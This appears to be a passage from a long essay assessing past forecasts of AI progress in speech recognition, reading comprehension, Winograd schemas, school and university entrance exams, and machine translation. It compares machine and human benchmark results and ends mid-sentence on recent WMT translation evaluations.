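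In August 2017 Microsoft also matched IBM's lower figure for human error. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, achieved partly by using earlier parts of the conversation to predict the next word. They gave no result for CallHome, where the best machine error rate in IBM's paper was still 3.5 points higher than the best transcriber's. They concluded that human performance is a range that depends on effort, much as Karpathy had about ImageNet.

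The 2016 parity claim was therefore fair if the comparison is with a professional transcriber doing ordinary work. It was ten months premature on Switchboard and wrong on CallHome if the comparison is with IBM's best transcriber. The system was also some way from being a product. Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans* (2016) reported that the team had spent more than a year on Switchboard alone and that the system could not keep up with live speech. Later systems could, and in 2020 Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel reported a 5.0% error rate on Switchboard with a delay of about one second.

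By then researchers had little room left to improve on the benchmark. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) puts the best published word error rate at 4.3%, and lowers it to 2.3% by correcting the official transcripts and changing the scoring rules. Some of the errors counted against both people and machines had been mistakes in the official transcripts.

Huang's 2015 forecast was right if it meant recognising words in telephone calls between strangers. But he wrote "understanding", and Microsoft described understanding as the next frontier in both of its announcements.

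### Brundage's 60%

In January 2017, between Microsoft's announcement and IBM's reply, Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of the year. His test was better-than-human results on about seven of ten benchmarks that experts would name. He added that he meant "better than the average human, and competitive with teams of humans", not perfect recognition. Those are two different human baselines, and the choice of baseline would soon prove important in the argument over Switchboard.

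A year later Brundage scored the forecast false, which added a squared error of

(0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

to his total, where a true verdict would have added 0.16. His Brier score for the whole 2017 set was 0.22. Four of the eleven forecasts he meant to count were wrong, and those four produced nearly three-quarters of his total penalty.

He made his best forecasts by extrapolating from past results. He plotted how well programs played a set of Atari video games, extended the curve by a year and read off a range. The three forecasts he made this way all came true and average 0.12, although two of them concern the same score and so are not really separate successes. He did worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a topic was. For speech, he trusted one optimistic expert in a field that, by his own account, he did not know much about. All his errors overestimated progress.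 He noted that this was partly because several of the forecasts set a minimum but no maximum, so faster progress than he expected could not have made them wrong.

His reasons for scoring it false were mostly about robustness, which matters for the test as written only if the experts would have chosen benchmarks with noise, accents or overlapping speakers. Baidu had already run a comparison that gives some idea of how a mixed set of benchmarks would have turned out.

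### Eleven tests against people

Baidu, where Andrew Ng had forecast a boom in voice search, published a new system in December 2015 in the paper *Deep Speech 2*. Its comparison with human transcribers is unusually useful because it tested the same system and the same kind of human on a range of recordings. Two online workers transcribed each clip of about five seconds, which they could replay freely, and Baidu kept the better transcript. Most of the workers were in the United States. The figures are word error rates in per cent.

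| Recordings | System | People |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud, 1992 set | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Newspaper text read aloud, 1993 set | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| Audiobooks, clear readers | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder readers | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Accents from non-English-speaking Europe | 17.55 | 12.76 |
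| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Newspaper text, quiet room | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Newspaper text, real noise (bus, café, street) | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Newspaper text, noise added by computer | 45.05 | 31.33 |

The system won four of the eleven tests, all of which used clear speech read aloud. Systems improved over the next two years, but to reach Brundage's seven in ten, they would have had to win on accented or noisy speech, unless the experts had named only easy tests. So he was probably right to score the forecast false on his written criterion as well.

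Real background noise multiplied the workers' error rate by about 3.4 and the system's by about 6.5, which shows how a machine could match people on one test and do much worse than them on another.

Awni Hannun, who led Baidu's first Deep Speech paper, used these results in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017). He compared the parity claims to saying that a self-driving car drives as well as a person after testing it in one town on a sunny day without traffic. He also cautioned against reading the near-tie on Indian accents as a success for the machine, because the workers were probably mostly American and he expected Indian listeners to make far fewer errors. Human error rates vary by accent, since people best understand the accents they grew up with.

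Microsoft said in its 2016 announcement that recognising speech at parties, while driving on the motorway and in unfamiliar accents still needed work. In Synced's *Q&A with Microsoft Chief Speech Scientist Xuedong Huang* (2018), Huang called the 5.1% result "only a tiny milestone". He also predicted that computers could reach human level in perception "in the next few years".

### Dinner with four friends

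To test speech more natural than a newspaper read aloud on a bus, the organisers of the CHiME speech challenges recorded twenty dinner parties in real homes. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (2018) reports that each party had two hosts and two guests, all friends, and lasted at least two hours. The four cooked in the kitchen, ate, and then moved to a living room, spending at least half an hour in each place. They could talk about anything. The main restriction was a ban on television and commercial music, for copyright reasons, which made the rooms a little quieter than those in many homes.

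Six Microsoft Kinect devices, two in each room, recorded the conversation from a distance with four microphones each. The guests also wore microphones in their ears. *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend* (2019) reports that more than one person was speaking in about a quarter of the evaluation audio and 40% of the development audio. Switchboard has almost none of this overlap because each caller has a separate line.

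The organisers' own system got 73.3% of the words wrong, and the best entry in the 2018 contest 46.1%. In 2019 a team from Hitachi and Paderborn University reduced that to 41.6% by separating the voices before recognising each one. Microsoft had reported 5.1% on Switchboard in the summer of 2017. The contest and Switchboard results are both sound, but either one alone would have given quite the wrong idea of how good speech recognition was in 2018.

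Even the 41.6% error rate understated the difficulty, because the contest told each system when every utterance began and ended. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020) added a version without that help, using the same party recordings. The organisers' newer system made errors on about 51% of the words with the timings and about 78% without them. A listener in the room doesn't get timings either, but can hear with both ears and see who is speaking.

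These figures have no human score to compare them with. The official transcribers could use the in-ear recordings, so their transcripts do not show how much speech a person would make out from across the kitchen.

### Black and white speakers

Speech recognition systems can transcribe even fairly clear recordings poorly. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used about 20 hours of audio and matched clips from the two groups by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. On average, the systems got 35% of the words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

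Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates of the five, at 27% and 15%. The company had reported 5.1% on Switchboard two years earlier, but that was a research system trained on thousands of similar calls.

The gap could have come from pronunciation or, since some of the speakers used African American English, from grammar and vocabulary. Koenecke and colleagues therefore compared the systems' errors on short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. The systems still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers, which points to pronunciation and to too little speech of that kind in the training data. The study did not compare the systems with a separate group of human listeners, but a person who grew up hearing both varieties would be very unlikely to miss a third of the words in one of them.

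### Whisper

In his review, Brundage had wondered whether speech recognition lacked only data. The largest sets of transcribed speech he knew of held around 20,000 hours, and he thought it might take "a few hundred thousand hours" to find out. OpenAI tried this in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues, describes Whisper, a system trained on 680,000 hours of web audio and whatever transcripts came with it. These transcripts were less reliable than the ones researchers usually paid for, but the speakers, microphones and rooms were far more varied.

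Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a system trained on audiobooks. On clear audiobooks, each got 2.7% of the words wrong. On thirteen other sets of English recordings, the audiobook system's error rate averaged roughly 30%, and Whisper's averaged less than half that. On interviews with Black Americans, from the collection that Koenecke and colleagues used, the error rate was 35.6% for the audiobook system and 16.2% for Whisper.

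Whisper got 13.8% of words wrong on Switchboard, well behind IBM's 2015 system. Unlike the older systems, it had not been trained on Switchboard. It was much more useful than they were on recordings its makers had never seen, but it would have looked like a step backwards to anyone who followed only that benchmark.

OpenAI also paid for human transcripts of 25 recordings, including broadcasts, internet calls and meetings. Four services used people alone, and they beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. A fifth, whose transcribers had computer help, beat it by 1.15 percentage points. The transcribers were professionals, so Whisper was probably better than a typical person on recordings of this kind. But the sample was small, and few of the recordings were like a noisy party.

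### Noise, accents, crowds and smaller languages

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech Recognition in Adverse Conditions by Humans and Machines*, directly compared several systems with ordinary listeners who were native speakers of British English. They added a steady hiss or pub noise to recorded sentences at different volumes, and also tested speech from people wearing face masks. The listeners did better than the older and smaller systems, but the largest version of Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about level. In Baidu's test nine years earlier, people had made roughly half as many errors as the machine in real noise.

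Accents still affect machine transcription, though less than in 2015. Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, found that Whisper recognised American and Canadian speakers better than British and Australian ones, and native speakers better than non-native ones. Human listeners' accuracy also varies by accent, so uneven scores alone do not show that Whisper is worse than people. Few tests give people and machines the same accented speech in the same noise.

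Systems are weakest when speakers overlap. The dinner-party recordings were still in use in *The CHiME-8 DASR Challenge* (2024), alongside easier ones such as a dinner in a single room. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews 32 entries from that contest and related ones, and concludes that casual speech in difficult rooms remains hard even for large combinations of systems. The best entries had an error rate of around 11% on office meetings, under a strict rule that also penalises giving a word to the wrong speaker. When a language model summarised the meetings, some transcripts with more than half the words wrong gave summaries about as good as those from the best transcripts.

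In smaller languages, accuracy is limited mostly by training data. Radford and colleagues estimated that Whisper's error rate in a language halves with every sixteenfold increase in transcribed audio, and most languages have very little. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages and gets fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78% of them. That is much better than having no system, but a single wrong character makes the whole word count as an error, so the word error rate can be several times higher. A fluent speaker would still do much better in many of these languages.

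### As well as a typical human

The median respondent to the 2016 survey gave machines an even chance of matching a typical person within ten years at transcribing varied accents against background noise. For English, this forecast is best judged right, and that judgment became defensible in 2024. By then, a system had matched or beaten ordinary listeners in several kinds of noise, and Whisper had nearly tied with professionals. The date could be 2022 if the comparison with professionals is accepted as evidence of how Whisper would compare with ordinary listeners. Huang's 2018 forecast for perception also came true for speech, if six years counts as "the next few".

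The best objection is that the 2024 test was too easy. Its listeners heard one person at a time reading sentences in a familiar accent, whereas a noisy environment usually means several people talking at once, some with accents the listener doesn't know. Machines still make many errors on such recordings, but we can't tell whether people would make fewer without scores for typical listeners on the same audio. Word error rate also treats all mistakes alike. People who can't make out a remark usually ask the speaker to repeat it, but Whisper sometimes makes up words instead. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, for example by adding violence.

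## Reading tests, common-sense tests and school exams

A system can transcribe a sentence correctly without knowing what it means. Researchers in the mid-2010s tested whether computers understood language by giving them questions about a paragraph, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and school exams. Some sceptics expected computers to keep failing these tests, and others expected them to pass by some trick.

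### Finding the answer in a paragraph

The fill-in-the-blank questions of Hermann and colleagues may not have required much reading. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 real questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Workers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answers in the text. The website disabled copying and pasting so that workers would use their own words. One question about a paragraph on rain was "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer was "gravity".

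Every answer is a phrase from the paragraph, so a computer can mark the test and a system never has to write its own sentences. In a sample of 192 questions, only 13.6% required combining information from several sentences.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of questions on which the system picks precisely the right phrase. F1 also gives credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

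P is the share of the words in the system's answer that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the system included. If the correct answer is "Scottish Parliament building" and the system picks "Scottish Parliament", P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 80%, but the exact-match score is zero.

The human baseline came from other workers, who answered the same questions at a suggested speed of 24 seconds each and were paid about six cents an answer. It mostly measured whether the questions were clear. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes one case in which two workers gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Scottish Parliament building" and a third wrote "Edinburgh". This difference lowered the human score, even though both answers are reasonable.

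Estimates of human performance also depended heavily on the method of measurement. Rajpurkar and colleagues first reported a human F1 of 86.8%. *NewsQA* (2016) cites their figure as 90.5% and reports 80.7% using its own method. The best published system at the time scored 77.8%, about 3 points below the 80.7% figure and nearly 13 below the 90.5% figure.

In January 2018 Alibaba, with 82.44%, and Microsoft, with 82.650%, passed the human exact-match score of 82.304%. The test set held roughly a tenth of the questions, and Alibaba's lead over the human score was about 14 answers in 10,000, effectively a tie. Bloomberg headlined its report *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). An article from The Verge, reproduced on downes.ca, quoted another headline warning that millions of jobs were at risk.

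Rajpurkar and his colleague Percy Liang told The Verge that the systems relied on matching patterns. If asked when somebody was born, a system would detect the word "when" and look for a date. Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I* compares this to taking the test in German without knowing any German, because you could still recognise dates and names and often guess right.

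Six months before the headlines, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had shown how much the systems depended on such tricks. Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each paragraph without changing the correct answer. If a question asked about a quarterback of a certain age, for instance, the added sentence might mention a second quarterback. The average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. When the added words did not have to be grammatical, the average for four of the systems fell to 7%.

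Another weakness was that systems could assume every question had an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) added more than 50,000 reasonable-looking questions that the paragraph did not answer, so systems also had to recognise when to give no answer. A strong system that had scored 86% F1 on the original test scored 66% on the new one. Gradient Flow reports that later systems made roughly half as many errors as the human workers on this type of test.

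Computers had matched the workers' score, as claimed, but the claim that they read better than people was wrong, and the test's creators said so at the time. Liang pointed out that primary-school reading tests were harder, because they ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (O'Brien, 2018) concluded that computers were "a long way from" reading general text as people do.

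The Verge's article went further, suggesting that machines might need "decades and decades" to understand text fully. It also noted that methods dismissed as cheating have a history of combining into something powerful, which turned out to be the better guide. Liang had mentioned college entrance exams as much harder than SQuAD. In November 2026 a reporter tried several systems on South Korea's exam. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and the free version of ChatGPT each answered all 28 English reading questions correctly. The questions are for people learning English, so they are easier than those in an exam for native speakers. The sceptics of 2018 were right about what SQuAD measured, but anyone who expected machines to need decades to pass exams of this kind was wrong.

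### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives his best-known example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." A system has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People know that an object must be smaller than its container, and they answer without noticing that the sentence is ambiguous.

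The designers paired the sentences to prevent shortcuts. The two sentences in each pair differ by a word or two and have opposite answers, and the test uses one of them at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is therefore right half the time, no better than guessing. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that could be solved by word association. For example, they ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

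Some people doubted from the start that this would be enough. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, emailed Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the sentences, and predicted that clever engineers would find brute-force ways to pass the test "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could do it.

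The first Winograd Schema Challenge took place in New York in July 2016. In the opening round, entrants had to work out what 60 pronouns referred to, mostly in passages from books, because matched pairs of Winograd sentences are slow to write. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, say that a system needed at least 90% in both rounds to be eligible for the $25,000 prize. The best of the six systems got 35 of the 60 right, or 58%, after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in its input. Guessing would have got about 26. No system qualified for the second round, which would have used true Winograd sentences, so it was not held. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, report that 21 volunteers had given the intended answer 91% of the time on the larger pool from which the questions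 came.

A few weeks later, Charlie Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum what he expected of the next contest, due in February 2018: "I don't think by the next one anybody is going to pass." No further contest was held because the sponsor withdrew, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. But Ortiz was right about the state of the field. Even late in 2018, systems built on BERT, a new language model from Google, did no better on a version of the test than always choosing the most common answer.

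The cancelled contest was also the subject of a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events. The question, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Anthony, 2018), attracted 77 forecasters, whose combined answer was 88.7%. The best published result on the standard set of sentences was close, at 90.1%. But the question stayed open until May 2020, six months after that result appeared, so the forecasters' answer probably reflects knowledge of the result more than foresight. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", and we judge that it cannot be settled, because the contest never took place.

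Scores rose quickly in 2019. In May, a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard 273 sentences. Kocijan was a graduate student at the time, which fit Hovy's prediction. In November, another team reached 90.1%. Both teams started with a language model that had learned to predict missing words in a vast amount of text, then trained it further on pronoun problems. The second team used about 44,000 problems written by online workers.

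By then researchers could test Ortiz's other prediction, that a winner would have shown "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge" of the kind people use every day. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and another organiser, Leora Morgenstern, concluded that it hadn't. Other researchers had found that word association alone could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, in one sentence a tree crashes through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired, and people talk of repairing roofs far more often than trees. The sentences had also been online for years, so a model could have learned from them. When researchers corrected for problems like these and marked more strictly, the scores dropped significantly.

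The designers had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve a pronoun because people use it to do so. Hofstadter was right that a machine would not need it. Ortiz correctly predicted when a machine would pass the test, but he was wrong about what passing would show.

The 2022 verdict is limited too, because the strict re-marking covered only models trained on labelled pronoun problems. Kocijan and colleagues noted that it did not cover newer models that learn from text alone. They thought a better test might be asking a system to read a long document and answer open questions in its own words. Leading models now do this routinely, so a judgement about 2019 systems is poor evidence about those of 2026.

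### An A on a quarter of the exam

School science exams seemed to call for common sense as well as facts, and nobody had written them with computers in mind. From October 2015 to February 2016, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle ran a contest on multiple-choice questions for eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14. One question was how a city could encourage people to save energy. The options were lower parking fees, bigger car parks, cheaper petrol and cheaper bus fares. Choosing the bus fares requires knowing how prices affect the way people travel and that "energy" here means fuel.

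*Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part and that the best score was 59.31%. Guessing would score 25%, and a simple Wikipedia search scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, also relied mainly on search. His program looked for texts in which the words of the question and of an answer appeared together, and he estimated that this alone could reach 55%. The rest came from clues such as the length of the answers. All three prize-winners said that scores of 80% or more would require deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge.

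The institute's own system, Aristo, scored far above 80% in 2019. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports a score of 91.6%, or 109 out of 119, on eighth-grade questions from New York State. Aristo averaged 93.3% on three exams written after the project began. The state counts 85% as meeting its standards "with distinction".

That grade covers only part of the exam, because Aristo skipped every question that had a diagram or required a written answer. In the eighth-grade exam, the remaining questions are about a quarter of the total, so a pupil who answered only those would fail.

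On the questions it attempted, Aristo seems to have relied less on shortcuts than the SQuAD systems had. When Clark and colleagues showed a retrained version only the answers, it scored 38%, so it usually needed the question. They also added four wrong options to each question, chosen to be hard for Aristo, and its score fell by only about 10%. This test was easier than Jia and Liang's because Aristo could train on the altered questions first. In 17 of a sample of 30 mistakes, Aristo had found no sentence supporting the right answer. It had found good support and still chosen wrongly in only four. In one of these, it chose astronomical units, which are used for distances within the solar system, as the best unit for distances to other solar systems.

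The prize-winners' prediction had no date, and whether it was right depends on what counts as reasoning. Aristo contained several programs built to reason, by linking facts together or by working out how a change in one quantity affects another, but most of its success came from BERT and a similar language model, which had been trained on huge amounts of text and then on exam questions. If the prize-winners meant that somebody would have to program in scientific reasoning, they were wrong. But Clark and colleagues found signs that the language models had learned "some form of reasoning" without being programmed to, which would make the prediction right in a way the prize-winners probably didn't expect.

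### Can a robot get into the University of Tokyo?

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot project, which aimed to pass a much harder exam. "Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo. The "robot" was only software, as one of the project's leaders explained in an interview for the institute. History of Information's *Can an Artificial Intelligence Get into the University of Tokyo?* gives the project's targets as a high score on the national admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own entrance exam in 2021.

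Noriko Arai, the project's director, wanted to find out which white-collar jobs a computer could do. She told Highlighting Japan (2016), a government magazine, that the real aim was to show the public what AI "can and cannot do". The robot's best subject was world history, where it scored 76 on a mock test, 30 points above the average. Her team had given it thousands of background facts, such as that people do nothing after they die.

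In November 2016 the team gave up the goal, after the robot's overall result on a version of the national test was almost the same as a year earlier and too low for the University of Tokyo. Arai said that AI was not good at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum" (The Japan Times, 2016). The researchers turned to the skills needed for written answers, and other work under the project's name continued. According to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*, a system from the telephone company NTT scored 185 on the 2019 national English test, well above the average candidate's score.

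LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, later tested OpenAI's general-purpose chatbots on the university's exam. GPT-4 failed in 2024. A newer model, o1, passed for the first time in 2025, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a company official who said that ChatGPT had not come close to passing "last year", which would mean 2025. But the official also said that getting from there to the top score took two years, which fits the 2024 failure better, so Kyodo's account is probably right.

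The result was clear in 2026, when LifePrompt gave GPT-5.2 Thinking pictures of that year's question papers and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large exam-preparation school, marked the written answers. The table gives total points.

| Exam | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Best successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, humanities (out of 550) | 452 | 434 |
| Tokyo, sciences (out of 550) | 503 | 453 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 |
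| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 |

In mathematics for science applicants it got all 120 points, up from 38 the year before. It did worst on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history, where it earned only 25% of the marks. World history had been the Todai Robot's best subject, but that was on a mock of the national test, which at the time asked candidates to choose or fill in short answers. Recalling that one event followed another is easier for a computer than explaining why, even when the computer outscores every applicant overall.

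Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, compared the result to a calculator outperforming people at arithmetic and said the exams concentrate too much on remembering and calculating. His criticism of the exams is fair, but the comparison understates the achievement, because a person using a calculator still has to read the question and decide what to calculate, which is where the Todai Robot had got stuck. The exams also have new questions every year, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

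The project's goal was met about three years late. The deadline was the end of the 2021 academic year, in March 2022, and the first system to pass had not been built for the exam. Arai was therefore right to doubt that the project would succeed on time. Her remark about grasping meaning was in the present tense and was true in 2016. It would be wrong only if taken as a permanent limit.

### Bill Gates and the textbook

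In a 2017 question-and-answer session on Reddit, Bill Gates described reading as the big milestone still ahead for AI. The World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* quotes his explanation that computers did not know how to represent knowledge "so they can't read a text book and pass a test". This was a reasonable description of AI at the time. The best entry in the Allen contest had recently scored below 60% on questions for 13-year-olds, and the Todai Robot team had just given up.

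Five years later, in mid-2022, Gates challenged OpenAI to train a system to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit. He writes in his 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun* that he chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as facts, and that he expected the work to take two or three years. Within a few months, the model that became GPT-4 got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. It also answered six open questions, and an outside expert gave it the top grade.

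GPT-4 had passed the test, but perhaps not by reading a textbook. It had learned from an enormous quantity of text, and nobody could say which book, if any, had taught it biology. In February 2024, Google came closer to what Gates had described when it gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book and other materials on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. A computer could therefore read a textbook and pass a test within about five and a half years of Gates's remark if GPT-4's result counts, and within about seven if only Gemini's does. Gates was wrong only about how long it would take after he set the challenge.

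Bill Gates made his other remark on the subject in a second Reddit session, in February 2018, when somebody asked which technological advance he most looked forward to in the next ten years. According to Reid's *Bill Gates Reveals The Technological Advance He's Looking Forward To*, he answered that he would be most amazed by computers able to "read and understand the text like humans do". The ten years came from the question, and Gates gave no probability, so this is closer to a hope than a forecast. If it counts as a forecast, it is due in February 2028.

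The forecast has already come true if it is judged by what computers can do with a text. They can answer questions about a long document, explain their answers and outscore the best applicants to the University of Tokyo. Gates's examples of what computers did not understand in 2018 were "vacation", "career" and "family", and a current chatbot can plan a holiday around a family's budget and two people's jobs. But "like humans do" could also mean that the computer must arrive at its answers the way a person does. No exam tests that, and on this reading the forecast will be as hard to settle in 2028 as it is now.

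## Translation and conversation judged by people

A sentence has many good translations and a remark has many good replies, so scores such as BLEU, which count words that match a reference text, are not enough to judge quality. The best evidence on whether machines translate or converse as well as people comes from human judges, whose judgments depend on who they are and how much text they see.

In a side-by-side rating, a judge reads the original and two translations, one by a person and one by a machine, without knowing which is which. The judge picks the better translation or calls a tie. Researchers usually set the ties aside and check how far the remaining votes are from an even split. If judges had no preference, n votes would behave like n coin tosses, so the human translation would get about n/2, with a standard deviation of √n / 2. With 100 votes, the standard deviation is 5, so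 a 55 to 45 split could easily be luck, but a 60 to 40 split, two standard deviations from even, probably isn't. The main alternative is to have a judge score one translation at a time from 0 to 100.

### Microsoft's tie

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had matched professional translators on Chinese news, using the 0-to-100 method. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine and human translations. The test sentences came from the 2017 contest at WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. Bilingual online workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and moved a slider to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Deliberately spoiled translations caught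 workers who weren't paying attention. Each average below is based on at least 1,827 scores.

| English version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translators, from scratch | 68.5 |
| People correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| The contest's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 |
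| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The half-point difference at the top of the table is not significant, so the result met the definition. But the table contains a second human translation from scratch, which scored nearly seven points lower. If that translation had been the human baseline, Microsoft could have claimed to beat people, and Sogou would already have reached parity. The winning system combined nine networks and scored 13 points higher than the translator Microsoft offered the public. Hassan and colleagues said the result might not apply to other languages or kinds of text.

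The definition has a weakness, because failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one. Careless judges, or too few of them, make a tie more likely. Microsoft had collected plenty of scores, so critics focused on the judges and the material they were shown.

### Whole articles and original Chinese

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators with nearly 14 years' experience on average to compare Microsoft's human and machine translations side by side. The translators judged both single sentences in random order and whole news articles. One group saw the Chinese and chose the version that better conveyed its meaning. Another saw only the English and chose the version that read better. These votes exclude ties.

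| Judged on | Votes for the person | Votes for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

The machine's lead on the meaning of single sentences could easily be due to chance. The 104 votes for the person on whole articles are about 2.2 standard deviations above an even split, which is statistically significant.

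Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately. One article concerned an app for getting badly parked cars moved, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The system rendered the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A judge who sees only one of those sentences may accept the name, because the inconsistency is visible only in the full article.

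The third row of the table is surprising because professionals who could not see the Chinese preferred the human translation even for single sentences. Läubli and colleagues suggest that most of the judges who saw the Chinese were native Chinese speakers and may have been more forgiving of English that followed the original closely.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found a problem with the test sentences, half of which were originally written in English. The contest's organisers had paid to have these translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the test sentences originally written in Chinese did have a more varied vocabulary.

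Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank human, Microsoft and Google translations, with the neighbouring sentences in view. They converted 6,675 pairwise comparisons into ratings with TrueSkill, a method designed to rank video game players. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation rated significantly higher than Microsoft's, 1.94 to 1.20. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's rated slightly higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

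Expertise mattered too. On the originally Chinese text, the professionals put the human version well ahead, 2.25 to 1.20, while the researchers' 1.32 to 0.94 was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more, as measured by

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is how often two judges agree and E is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The professionals got 0.25 and the researchers 0.13, so even experts disagreed a good deal about which translation was better.

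Toral and colleagues found the most damaging evidence in Microsoft's own data. They separated the original scores by the language each sentence was originally written in. The human translation led by about five points out of 100 on the Chinese half but had no lead on the English half. Microsoft's online workers had noticed a difference, but averaging the two halves had hidden it.

Changing the judges or the sentences was not always enough to reverse the result. In the first row of Läubli's table, professionals judged isolated sentences from articles written in Chinese and still had no clear preference. They clearly preferred the human translation only when they saw the whole article. In March 2018 Microsoft had therefore reached parity on isolated sentences, half of them simplified by an earlier translation, but not on Chinese news articles. The claim would have been safer against a weaker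 human baseline, since Microsoft's system clearly beat translations by non-professionals. One question in the 2016 survey used such a baseline, a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating.

### Professionals against newer systems

The WMT contests have since adopted most of what the critics asked for, including whole documents and professional judges. In one of their methods, MQM, the judges mark every error and its severity, and each error lowers the score. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the MQM results for 2022 to 2024. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation came top in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, where it came 12th of 16, though this may be as much because the human translation was weak as because the machines were strong. In 2024, human translations came top in none of the three language pairs. They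 placed second for Japanese to Chinese, eighth for English to Spanish, and sixth and ninth for English to German, which had two human translations.

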